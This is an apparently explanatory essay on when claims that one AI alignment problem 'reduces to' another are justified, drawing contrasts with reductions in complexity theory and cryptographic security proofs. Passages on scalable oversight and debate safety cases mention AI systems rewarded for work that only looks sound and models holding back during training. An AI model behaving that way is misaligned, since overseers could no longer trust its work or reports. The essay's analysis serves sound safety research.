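# Standards of Evidence for Claiming That One AI Alignment Problem Reduces to Another

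## What a reduction claim says

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The problem is large, so researchers divide it, and they often say that one part "reduces to" another. A reduction claim states that solving problem B, the subproblem, is enough to solve problem A, the target problem, with acceptable overhead.

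Computer scientists give "reduces to" an exact meaning and check such claims by proof. In writing about alignment, the phrase covers a much wider range of claims, from conditionals that state every premise to hunches about where the difficulty lies.

### Outer alignment, inner alignment and scalable oversight

Outer alignment concerns the choice of a training objective. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise the objective it was given. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Many people roll through stop signs, so a perfect imitator would too. Rare hazards also count for little in the average score, so a model can improve its score by predicting routine driving more closely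 while getting worse at avoiding collisions.

Inner alignment concerns what training produces. Even with a good objective, the model may end up pursuing something else that happened to fit the training data, and the difference may show only in new situations. A cow detector has no real goals, but it can fail in the same way. If it is trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields, it may come to rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the same example but treat it as a fault in the objective, because they count the choice of training data as part of the objective. So whether a failure counts as outer or inner misalignment depends partly on what the objective is defined to include.

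Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge AI systems' work when people cannot check it unaided. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI research agent that runs in a sealed datacentre for twelve hours, does what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Training such an agent requires someone to score the paper. If the scorer can only tell whether it looks sound, training will reward papers that look sound even when they are wrong.

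The last two examples suggest how solving one part might also solve another. A developer who could score such papers correctly would have a good objective to train on. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, concludes in a 2025 post on the same work that solving scalable oversight "effectively provides a solution to outer alignment". That is a reduction claim, with outer alignment as the target and scalable oversight as the subproblem.

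### Which way the claim points

"A reduces to B" means that a solution to B is enough to solve A. The University of Washington's lecture slides *P vs. NP and Reductions* (2022) compare this to calling a software library. If a program for A can do its job by calling a library that solves B, then A reduces to B, and A is no harder than B apart from the work of translating between them. Students on that course reduced a baseball question, whether the Seattle Mariners could still win their division, to finding the largest flow through a network. Their program turned the remaining games into a network, called a flow solver and used the result to answer the question.

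The word "reduces" suggests that B is smaller or simpler than A, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. The same slides reduce the problem of colouring a graph with two colours, which is easy, to colouring it with three, for which nobody has an efficient method. A reduction claim can therefore be true but useless as a plan for solving A. It also leaves open the possibility of solving A without solving B.

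Reducing A to B can show either that A is easy, if B is easy, or that B is hard, if A is hard. Alignment writers have used reductions in both ways. The LessWrong wiki has an entry, *FAI-complete*, on problems equivalent to building "Friendly AI", an older name for a safe and beneficial superintelligence. It includes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, would give its owner everything Friendly AI was supposed to provide if it could correctly answer "What should I do?" Friendly AI thus reduces to building such an oracle, which leads to the pessimistic conclusion that the oracle is no easier to build than Friendly AI.

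Two claims in the alignment literature come close to reductions in the technical sense, and both say that solving certain problems would be enough to solve alignment or part of it. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) argues that alignment needs only a good training objective when no small number of decisions can do much harm before developers retrain the system. The other claim concerns debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. UK AISI holds that debate solves outer alignment given assurance that the models do not hold back in training, a remedy for flawed arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find, and good human judgement.

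People often reverse the direction of a reduction in ordinary speech. When they say that a restaurant comes down to its location, they mean that it will fail without a good one, not that a good location is enough. Computer science students make the same mistake with formal reductions. The University of Washington's *Comments on NP-completeness proofs* lists the "backwards reduction" as a common error, and Gal-Ezer and Trakhtenbrot's *Identification and addressing reduction-related misconceptions* (2016) is about such misunderstandings.

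Reductions are sometimes read backwards in alignment too. A commenter on Christiano's post judged that current techniques are good enough that "we can declare victory on the low-stakes alignment problem", and inferred that outer alignment is mostly solved. Christiano had argued the converse, that a good objective is enough for the low-stakes case. Success in that case is evidence of a good objective only if success is impossible without one. A system might behave well on average because of what it absorbed from human text, despite a poor objective. Christiano does write that the low-stakes case "effectively isolates" the problem of finding a good objective, and the commenter may have relied on that remark, but it needs its own argument.

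### Four weaker claims in similar words

Much of what sounds like a reduction claim is something else, often something true and useful.

A related claim is that B is necessary for A. Hubinger judges his eleven proposals on four components that he thinks are "necessary in any story about how to build safe advanced AI". These are outer alignment, inner alignment, whether developers could adopt the training method without losing their lead, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. None of the four is enough alone. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem*, makes a stronger necessity claim about agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed minds are. According to the post, there is no good reason to expect outer alignment in very capable systems unless someone solves agent foundations or comes to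 understand minds well enough in some other way. Even if that is true, people might have a finished theory of agents and still not know how to train a safe one.

Necessity claims rule out shortcuts. The *FAI-complete* entry contains one alongside the oracle argument: a "tool AI" would face so many chances to make a catastrophic choice that its builders would have to solve Friendly AI anyway. An earlier wording on the Alignment Forum made the same point about a "Nanny AI", a moderately superhuman system meant to hold off anything stronger. The oracle argument includes a procedure for getting from B to A, which is to ask the oracle, but the tool and nanny arguments include none, because in them Friendly AI has to come first. The entry uses one label for all of these. Such labels have moved far from their mathematical meaning, and LessWrong's *AI-complete* entry says that people usually use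 that parent term just to convey how difficult a problem is.

Another claim is that progress on B helps with A. Christiano thinks that defining a good objective probably requires some way of "knowing what the model knows", and that success at this is "likely to be an important ingredient for robustness as well". He doesn't say how much it would help or claim that it would solve robustness. Progress on B may help a great deal with A even if a complete solution to B would not be enough to solve A. It is also possible that a complete solution would be enough but a nearly complete one would help little, because a reduction assumes a library that works. For example, if a library answers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, a program that calls it a thousand times gets every answer right in only about 37 per cent of runs.

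Claims of neglect are also different from reduction claims. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "barely anyone is going for the throat" of the core difficulties in aligning superhuman systems. His evidence was that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and around seven people on the relevant team at OpenAI. Those numbers are long out of date, but people still make this type of claim. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents its method as a contribution to "two relatively underexplored areas in scalable oversight", formal safety guarantees and methods for agents that act over many steps. A survey of who works on what could settle such a claim, but it wouldn't show what a solution would achieve. Neglect is a reason to work on B only for someone who already has grounds to think that B matters.

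The claim most similar to a reduction claim is that A divides into B and C. Christiano writes that one can "approximately split the full alignment problem into two parts", the low-stakes case and the handling of catastrophes. A successful split reduces A to B and C together, so solving both solves A, but solving only one does not. The split also has to account for any part of A that neither B nor C covers, and by writing "approximately" Christiano concedes that there may be one. He says that he knows how to define the low-stakes part but does not quite know how to formulate the other.

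A valid split can still produce subproblems that are harder than the original. Turner (2022) makes this objection in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Christiano calls inner and outer alignment useful handles, but says they "don't carve the problem space cleanly enough to be good research problems", which is partly why he works on the low-stakes case.

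Even when a paper uses the verb "reduce", the reader may have to work out what kind of claim it makes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to "reduce alignment to generalization". They replace a single objective with a large family of requirements, each with its own error measure, data and pass mark. The system trains on some of them, and the question is whether it also succeeds on requirements it was not trained on. Part of this is a theorem. Under their formula, one needs 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95 per cent confidence, how far success on the training requirements overstates success on the whole family.

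That result covers the family of requirements, and people's intentions enter only through the choice of family. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say in their abstract that it remains open how to choose requirements that capture what we want, and when learning generalises to unseen requirements. The second question is the subproblem. The first is the remainder, the part of the target that stays open after someone solves the subproblem. Measured against alignment in the ordinary sense, their reduction claim has a large remainder.

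### What rests on such claims

Researchers decide what to work on partly based on which reduction claims they believe. Christiano chose to begin with the low-stakes case, and UK AISI's alignment team based one of its research agendas on the gaps in AISI's argument about debate. Besides a solution to B, each reduction argument needs bridging assumptions, the premises without which the step from B to A fails. If one of them is false, a team can spend years solving B without making progress on A.

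Decisions about releasing AI systems may also come to depend on reduction claims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers or regulators can use one to decide whether to deploy. According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing similar documents. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a reduction step, that good performance in the debate game implies the system is mostly honest. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how an error in such a step, a mistaken judgement about what research results imply for alignment,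 could put a misaligned system into use before anyone catches the mistake.

Practical experience has so far done little to correct reduction claims. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that safety cases for alignment have tended to justify a system after it is developed, whereas safety-critical industries use them to consider hazards throughout a system's life.

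The largest reduction claim, that safety from AI reduces to alignment, usually goes unstated. Großmann (2026) disputes it in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that individually aligned systems can form harmful collectives, and that even an aligned collective can do damage once it meets institutions and changing incentives. He also argues that no one can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. That argument is weaker, because the computational limits he cites are worst-case results and he grants that restricted systems may be easier to verify. His objection about collectives does not depend on those limits. Anyone who claims that aligned systems lead to a safe society therefore needs an argument for that step.

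A reader who meets a reduction claim can put these questions to it:

- Does the author assert that B is enough for A, or only that B is necessary, helpful, neglected or one part among several?
- Can the author write it as an explicit conditional: if someone solves B to this standard, and these assumptions hold, then A has a solution to that standard?
- What remains open after a solution to B, and how much guarantee or extra computation does the step from B to A cost?
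- Must the conclusion hold in every case, on average over a stated distribution, or in the situations somebody thinks likely?
- Who has looked for a counterexample, or at least for a failure story, a concrete and plausible account of how the method goes wrong?
- Has anyone supplied B in an experiment and measured whether A followed?

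## How reductions work in complexity theory

Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. A problem in this sense is a set of instances. Independent set, for example, is the problem of deciding, for any graph (a network of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges) and any number k, whether one can pick k vertices with no edge between any two of them. An algorithm solves the problem only if it gives the right answer for every graph and every k.

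### Many-one and Turing reductions

A many-one reduction from A to B translates each instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B with the same yes-or-no answer. It is called many-one because f may send many instances of A to a single instance of B.

The definition also limits the resources that f may use. Without a limit the claim would be nearly empty, because f could solve x by brute force and then output some instance of B with the same answer. The usual limit is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Some questions need a tighter limit. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), Bill Gasarch allows f only linear time, because he is comparing problems that already have fairly fast algorithms and a slow translation would hide the differences between them.

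A Turing reduction is a more flexible kind of reduction, an algorithm for A that may call a solver for B as often as its time limit allows and use the answers in any way. Theorists call the imagined solver an oracle and count each call as one step, however long a real solver would take. Suppose an oracle determines only whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. An algorithm can use it to find such an assignment. It first calls the oracle to check that one exists, then sets the first variable to true and calls the oracle on the formula that remains. If the answer is no, it switches that variable to false. It repeats this for each remaining variable, so a formula with n variables takes n + 1 calls.

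A many-one reduction amounts to a Turing reduction that makes one oracle call, at the end, and returns the answer unchanged. Replacing the oracle with a real solver turns either kind of reduction into a working algorithm. The solver must run on every call, so the computation it adds depends on the number of calls and the size of the instances.

### From 3-SAT to independent set

An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each made of three literals with "or" between them. A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Take this formula:

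(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z)

The reduction translates the formula into an instance of independent set by drawing a triangle for each clause, with one vertex for each literal. The first triangle has vertices x, y and z, and the second has not x, y and not z. The reduction then adds an edge between any two vertices whose literals contradict each other, which here connects x to not x and z to not z. The two y vertices are not connected, since both can be true at once. The reduction sets k to the number of clauses, which is 2. The graph has six vertices and eight edges, and the question is whether it contains an independent set of size 2.

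It does, because the two y vertices form one. The matching assignment makes y true, which satisfies both clauses whatever x and z are.

One example does not show that the translation always works. For that, one has to prove two things about any formula with m clauses.

First, suppose some assignment makes the formula true. Every clause then contains at least one true literal, so we can pick one vertex with a true literal from each triangle. These m vertices come from different triangles, so no triangle edge joins any two of them. No contradiction edge does either, because an assignment cannot make both x and not x true. The m vertices therefore form an independent set.

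Now suppose that the graph has an independent set of size m. Each vertex of a triangle has an edge to the other two, so the set contains at most one vertex from each triangle. There are m triangles, so it contains exactly one from each. No two of the chosen literals contradict each other, so an assignment can make them all true and give the remaining variables either value. Every clause then has a true literal, so the formula is true.

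Someone can check the reduction by checking these two arguments, without knowing how to solve either problem. Each argument catches a different kind of mistake. If the designer had forgotten the edges between contradictory literals, the first argument would still hold but the second would fail. For example, the formula (x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x) can never be true, yet its graph would be two separate triangles, which have an independent set of size 2. If the designer had instead drawn an edge between every pair of vertices, the second argument would hold but the first would fail, because the graph for the original formula would have no independent set of size 2 even though the formula can be true.

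The checker must also confirm that the reduction runs in polynomial time. Building the graph means comparing every pair of its 3m vertices, so the number of steps grows roughly as m². People usually skip this check. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow discusses a similar step in a different proof, the claim that a computer can evaluate a simple combination of logical operations in polynomial time. He had left it out of an earlier write-up because it was "so painfully obviously true", but found it very complicated to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

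The proof covers only the yes-or-no answer. The example graph has seven independent sets of size 2, but six of the eight possible assignments make the formula true. Counting the independent sets of that size would therefore give the wrong number of satisfying assignments.

### Composition and size

Exact reductions compose. If f translates A into B and g translates B into C, then applying f and then g translates A into C and preserves the answer. For example, suppose we remove the edges from the example graph and draw an edge between every pair of vertices that had none. The new graph has seven edges, one for each of the seven independent sets of two vertices. Independent sets in the old graph become cliques in the new one, which are sets of vertices with an edge between every two. Combining this step with the reduction from 3-SAT to independent set therefore reduces 3-SAT to the problem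 of finding a clique of a given size.

Running time grows along a chain of reductions. If f takes n^2 steps on an input of length n, its output can be about n^2 symbols long. If the number of steps g takes is the cube of its input length, running f and then g takes about n^6 steps. That is still polynomial, so theorists can chain any fixed number of polynomial-time reductions and the result is still a polynomial-time reduction.

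The Cook–Levin theorem, from the early 1970s, shows that every problem in NP reduces to the problem of satisfying a logical formula. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers a computer can check quickly given the right evidence, such as a satisfying assignment. Because reductions compose, a fast algorithm for independent set would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Gasarch finds this a more compelling reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists than the failure of many people to find one.

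The polynomial-time standard doesn't distinguish between reductions that increase a problem's size by different polynomial amounts, but the difference can matter. The worked example turns m clauses into 3m vertices, and m^2 vertices would also have met the standard. Suppose someone found an algorithm for independent set that took 2^√N steps on N vertices. With N = 3m, solving a formula with m clauses would take 2^√(3m) steps. With N = m^2, it would take 2^m steps, which is usually no better than trying every assignment.

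Even 3m vertices can be too many. A formula with 100 variables can have 1,293,600 different clauses, and its graph would then have about 3.9 million vertices. Trying all 2^100 assignments would take far less time than an exponential search through such a graph. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane dealt with this problem with the sparsification lemma, which replaces a formula with a collection of formulas in which the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. The original can be true exactly when at least one of the new formulas can. The collection may contain as many as 2^(εn) formulas, where ε is any small constant chosen in advance. A solver for sparse formulas then has to run on each of them, so this is a Turing reduction with an exponential number of calls. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) explains that this is acceptable if the goal is only to beat an algorithm that takes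 2^(cn) steps, since one can choose ε smaller than c.

### The refutations of October 2026

Researchers use chains like these to argue that many problems have no fast algorithm. They can rarely prove this outright, so they start from a hypothesis, most famously the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH holds that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. By sparsification and the triangle construction, ETH implies that independent set also needs exponential time.

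OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, leaving out a constant in the exponent. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c > 0 the algorithm is eventually faster than 2^(cn). Anthropic released its own refutation, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a stronger claim about formulas with longer clauses, is also false because it implies ETH.

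Two other hypotheses had already been refuted that month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the standard algorithm takes n^2 steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every two points of a network, and the standard algorithm takes n^3. Many lower bounds relied on the hypotheses that neither exponent could be reduced. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, starting from an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered.

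Claude's new algorithm applies to both 3SUM and APSP through old reductions. Earlier researchers had reduced both to a problem about sparse graphs, in which one must decide for each edge whether it belongs to a triangle, as evidence that the triangle problem is hard. Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version of the triangle problem quickly, and the old reductions needed only slight changes to produce lopsided instances. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that "reductions are also algorithms." Vassilevska Williams and Williams had shown in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that either every problem on their list has an algorithm with an exponent below 3 or none does, and until October most people expected that none did.

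These reductions also let researchers calculate in advance exactly how much of an improvement on one problem carries over to another. A problem called MonoConvolution, about matching entries in three sequences, reduces to 3SUM, and its standard algorithm takes about n^1.5 steps. An algorithm for 3SUM with exponent 2 − ε gives one for MonoConvolution with exponent 1.5 − ε/(8 − 2ε), apart from logarithmic factors. The new 3SUM algorithm has ε = 0.0008, so the exponent for MonoConvolution falls only from 1.5 to 1.4999.

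All of these reductions remained valid after the refutations, which changed the standing of the results at either end. The direction of the known reductions determined how it changed.

| Problem | Known reductions | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-shortest path; edit distance between trees | To APSP and from it | Faster algorithms |
| Whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line | From 3SUM only | No faster algorithm, but the 3SUM argument that none exists is gone |
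| Whether two of n lists of 0s and 1s never have a 1 in the same place | From the satisfiability problem in SETH only | No faster algorithm, but the SETH argument that none exists is gone |
| Independent set | To 3-SAT and from it | Faster algorithm |
| Travelling salesman; subset sum | To 3-SAT, with many more variables | Nothing new |

Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false. Likewise, the three-points problem may still need n^2 steps, though researchers have lost one reason to think so.

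### How far the fast 3-SAT algorithm spreads

The worked example reduces 3-SAT to independent set, so by itself it does not turn the faster algorithm now known for 3-SAT into one for independent set. That requires a reduction from independent set to 3-SAT that doesn't add many variables. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the reductions of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane are of this kind and cover a large class of problems that includes independent set.

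Independent set qualifies because it can be encoded as 3-SAT using a number of variables proportional to n, the number of vertices. The encoding has one variable for each vertex, true if the vertex is in the set. For each edge, a clause requires at least one of its two ends to be out of the set. An adding circuit, written out as clauses, ensures that at least k vertices are in the set, and the number of extra variables it needs is also proportional to n. The new algorithm for 3-SAT therefore solves independent set in less than exponential time.

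The method fails for problems whose solution must form a single connected piece. Whether any two chosen vertices share an edge can be checked one pair at a time, but connectedness can't be checked this way. For example, three vertices in a row are connected, but the two end vertices alone are not. The natural way to encode connectedness is to have each vertex name a parent in a tree. Naming one of n vertices takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. With that number in place of n, the exponent in the new algorithm's running time becomes roughly n √(log n) log log n. This is larger than n, so the algorithm is slower than trying all 2^n sets of vertices. Similar growth in the number of variables explains why the method doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem. Fortnow writes that a faster algorithm would reach all of NP only if 3-SAT could be solved in 2^(n^o(1))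 steps, where the power of n itself shrinks towards zero. The new result is far from that bound.

### Replacing a failed premise

Proposals for new hypotheses followed quickly. Gasarch suggested that 3SUM might still need n^1.5 steps, while allowing that an AI could find a faster algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* considers a weaker version of ETH, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c < 1. The October algorithm does not contradict this version, because its exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually grows larger than n^c for every such c.

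Some of the old lower bounds do not transfer automatically to the new hypothesis, because their reductions add too much overhead. Sparsification with a fixed ε creates up to 2^(εn) formulas, which was acceptable beside 2^(cn) but is far more than 2^(n^0.99). *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) avoids sparsification by measuring a formula by its variables and clauses together. Another approach is to let ε shrink as n grows and track the overhead more carefully. In both cases, changing the hypothesis requires rechecking the overhead of each step in the reduction.

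The refutation of ETH has not made 3-SAT any quicker to solve in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. ETH was a claim about running time as the number of variables grows without limit. Applying it to formulas of ordinary size required a further assumption, which may still be sound.

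### The contrast with alignment

Reduction claims in alignment lack most of what made this accounting possible. For example, UK AISI claims that a solution to scalable oversight effectively solves outer alignment. Stating this as a many-one reduction would require a set of instances of outer alignment. An instance might be a task together with what the developer wants from it, but researchers have no agreed way to write down what someone wants so that a translation could take it as input. Without an agreed set of instances, counterexamples are harder to establish. The formula that exposed the missing edges was plainly an instance of 3-SAT, so nobody could dismiss it. When a critic describes a situation in which an alignment method fails, the method's defenders can reply that it was never meant for such cases.

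Outer alignment doesn't have a yes-or-no answer either. A training objective might be good enough for writing software but poor for giving medical advice, and people may disagree about both judgments. A reduction claim about a problem whose solutions vary in quality needs a rule like the one for MonoConvolution, which relates the quality of a solution to the subproblem to the quality of the resulting solution to the target problem.

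Overhead is also harder to compare in alignment. Complexity theorists count steps, but an alignment method may use extra computing power, take up experts' time, delay a release or make the finished system less capable, and no common unit covers all of these. Hubinger's requirement that developers be able to adopt a method without losing their lead sets a limit, but that limit depends on what competitors are doing.

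These gaps also make it hard to chain claims together. UK AISI's argument runs from debate to scalable oversight and from there to outer alignment. Such a chain holds only if debate provides oversight as good as the second step requires. If debate gives judgements that are right on average but the second step requires them to be right every time, the conclusion doesn't follow even if each step is sound. This problem can't arise in the chain from 3-SAT to clique, because the second translation works on any graph the first one produces.

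Perhaps the biggest practical difference appears when a premise fails. After October 2026, complexity theorists could look up which lower bounds had depended on the 3SUM hypothesis, because each paper had named the hypothesis it used. If someone showed that human judges cannot reliably assess debates between AI systems, researchers would have to read alignment plans one at a time to find out which had assumed that judges can.

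## How reductions work and fail in cryptography

Cryptographers use reductions to argue that nobody can break a scheme. They prove that anyone who could break it could also solve some problem, such as factoring large numbers, that nobody has managed to solve. This proof, called a security reduction, reduces the hard problem to breaking the scheme. For a designer, it works like the reduction claims in alignment, because the scheme is supposed to be secure if the problem is hard.

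### A security reduction step by step

RSA is a method for encrypting and signing messages. A signer publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e, and keeps another exponent d secret. Anyone can raise a number x to the power e and take the remainder on division by N. Someone who knows d can easily recover x by raising the result to the power d and taking the remainder again. The RSA assumption is that nobody else can recover a random x when N is large.

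Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, analysed a signing method called full-domain hash (FDH). The signer applies a hash function, a public function whose outputs look random, to turn the message into a number h between 0 and N, then raises h to the power d to get the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and seeing whether the result is h.

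The proof starts by defining the attack. The attacker knows the public key, can compute as many hashes as time allows, and can ask the signer to sign any messages. The attack succeeds if it produces a valid signature on a message the signer has not signed, even a meaningless one. Such definitions are easy to get wrong. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls a researcher whose formula was meant to express that his operating system had no leaks. Lipton showed him that every possible function satisfied it.

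Suppose somebody has a working attack. The proof turns it into a program for undoing RSA. The program receives a random number y and must find the x whose e-th power leaves the remainder y. It runs the attack and plays the part of the signer, which is difficult because it must supply signatures without knowing d.

The program can sign messages without d because it also supplies the hashes. The proof treats the hash function as ideal, meaning it returns a fresh random number for each new message, so the program can choose those numbers. For most messages, it picks a random r and gives r^e as the hash, so the signature is r. With toy values N = 33 and e = 3, it might pick r = 2 and give 8 as the hash. The signature is then 2, since 2^3 = 8. For one message, which it picks at random beforehand, it gives y as the hash.

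The attacker cannot tell y from the other hashes, since they all look random. If the attacker forges a signature on the message whose hash is y, the forgery is a number whose e-th power is y, so the program has inverted RSA on y. If the attacker forges a signature on a different message, or asks for a signature on the message whose hash is y, the program fails.

The proof shows that if nobody can undo RSA with more than a certain small probability, and the hash function behaves like an ideal one, then nobody can forge FDH signatures in about the same time with more than a certain larger probability. The condition on the hash function is a bridging assumption, because a real hash function is a fixed program with no randomness in it. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi devised schemes that are secure with an ideal hash function but insecure with any real one. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical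 Perspectives on Provable Security*, reply that all such examples are contrived and have no relation to practice, although they criticize many other security proofs.

### Loss

The program succeeds only if the attacker forges a signature on the special message. If the attacker computes q_hash hashes and sees q_sig signatures, the chance of this is about 1 in q_hash + q_sig. The bound on the chance of forgery is therefore q_hash + q_sig times the bound on the chance of undoing RSA, and this factor is the loss. Bellare and Rogaway consider an attacker who computes 2^60 hashes and sees 2^30 signatures. Even if the chance of undoing RSA is 2^-61, their theorem guarantees only that the chance of forgery is at most about one half.

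Cryptographers often measure security in bits. A problem offers 128 bits if an attacker who does 2^s steps of work succeeds with probability at most 2^(s-128). Suppose that undoing RSA offers 128 bits for some size of N, and that an attacker on FDH spends 2^60 steps computing 2^60 hashes. The chance of undoing RSA in that many steps is at most 2^-68. Multiplying by the loss of 2^60 bounds the chance of forgery at 2^-8, or 1 in 256. A scheme with 68 bits of security would give the same bound, so the proof guarantees about 68 bits for FDH when RSA offers 128.

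A signer can make up for the loss by using a larger N. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that FDH needs an N of 3,447 bits to match the guarantee that a scheme with almost no loss gives at 1,024 bits, a size recommended in 1996. Signing time grows roughly as the cube of the length of N, so signing would take up to 38 times as long.

Bellare and Rogaway's own remedy was a new scheme, the probabilistic signature scheme (PSS). The signer mixes a fresh random string into each message before hashing, so the program no longer has to guess which message the attacker will forge. The bound has an added term, 3q^2(2^-k0 + 2^-k1), instead of the loss factor. Here q is the total number of hashes and signatures, k0 is the length of the random string, and k1 is the length of a hash inside the signature. For q = 2^60, the term is about 0.02 when both lengths are 128 bits, as in Bellare and Rogaway's illustration,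 and about 2^-133 when both are 256 bits.

*On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) keeps the scheme and improves the proof. Its program can sign messages for a share p of the hashes, and puts y into the rest by giving y × r^e as the hash. It answers all q_sig signature requests with probability at least p^q_sig, and can use the forgery with probability 1 - p. The best choice of p gives a loss of about 2.7 × q_sig, however many hashes the attacker computes. With 2^30 signatures, the proof guarantees about 97 bits of security for the scheme if the underlying problem has 128. The improvement matters because a signer can refuse to sign more than 2^30 messages, but only computing power limits how many hashes an attacker can compute.

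A large loss weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that the scheme is weak, and Bellare and Rogaway stressed that they were not calling FDH bad. In 2002 Coron published a proof that the loss in his own reduction was essentially unavoidable. Kakvi and Kiltz (2012), in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash*, found that Coron's proof applies only to functions with a property that RSA lacks at practical sizes. They also proved FDH secure with almost no loss, under a stronger assumption than the usual one about RSA.

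Loss can also come from the number of users. Most classic definitions consider an attack on one user, but a real attacker can often try n users with roughly the effort of attacking one, which can multiply the chance of breaking into at least one account by n. With a million users, this could remove another 20 bits of security. Koblitz and Menezes point out that a risk that is acceptable for one user may be unacceptable for the whole system.

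### Proved schemes that failed

OAEP is a way of padding a message with random data before encrypting it with RSA or a similar function. Bellare and Rogaway introduced it in 1994, and cryptographers believed that they had proved it secure against a strong attacker. This attacker wants to read one encrypted message and can have any other encrypted message decrypted, including ones they construct after seeing the target. OAEP with RSA became the industry standard.

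Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that no such proof existed. Bellare and Rogaway had proved that OAEP had a property they called plaintext awareness. In 1998 Bellare, Desai, Pointcheval and Rogaway proved that a stronger property, also called plaintext awareness, gives security against this attacker, but nobody had proved that OAEP had the stronger property.

The original argument for OAEP's security replaced the decryption service with a program that searched a list of hash queries for the ones behind each encrypted message. That list included the queries behind the target message, which the attacker had not made, so the program had information the attacker lacked. The program was also useless for a reduction, because anyone who knew those values could already undo the encryption. Shoup proved that no standard reduction can fill the gap for OAEP in general if it uses the attacker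 and the encryption function only through their inputs and outputs. RSA-OAEP turned out to be secure anyway, given an ideal hash function, but Shoup describes this as happening "essentially by accident, rather than by design", since it relies on special algebraic properties of RSA.

A similar gap had worse consequences for OCB2, a fast method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the recipient detect any change to it. OCB2 uses an ordinary cipher E with a secret mask D. It computes E(D + M) for some message blocks M and D + E(D + M) for others, where + combines two strings bit by bit so that adding the same string twice cancels it. An attacker who obtains both results for the same M can add them to get D. The designer proved this component secure in 2004, provided that nobody uses both forms on the same input. But OCB2 can violate that condition when it decrypts a message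 that an attacker has altered.

*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed how to forge messages after seeing one encrypted message. Inoue and Minematsu had gone back to the proof for teaching, and at first they tried to repair what looked like a small flaw. Within weeks, other researchers could recover whole messages. The International Organization for Standardization, which had standardised OCB2 in 2009, then moved to withdraw it. In both OAEP and OCB2, the error was in how two correct results were combined.

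A correct proof can also describe the wrong attack. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. The devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Lindell's 2009 security proof for this procedure treated each point as a single object, so the displayed number depended on both coordinates. Real devices use only the x-coordinate of each point to compute the number.

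In 2018 Biham and Neumann described an attacker who sits between the devices and replaces each y-coordinate with 0. The displayed numbers still match, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with the key 0, which the attacker knows. The attack worked on every Bluetooth implementation. Other attacks use information that the definition leaves out, such as how long a device takes to reject a false authentication code.

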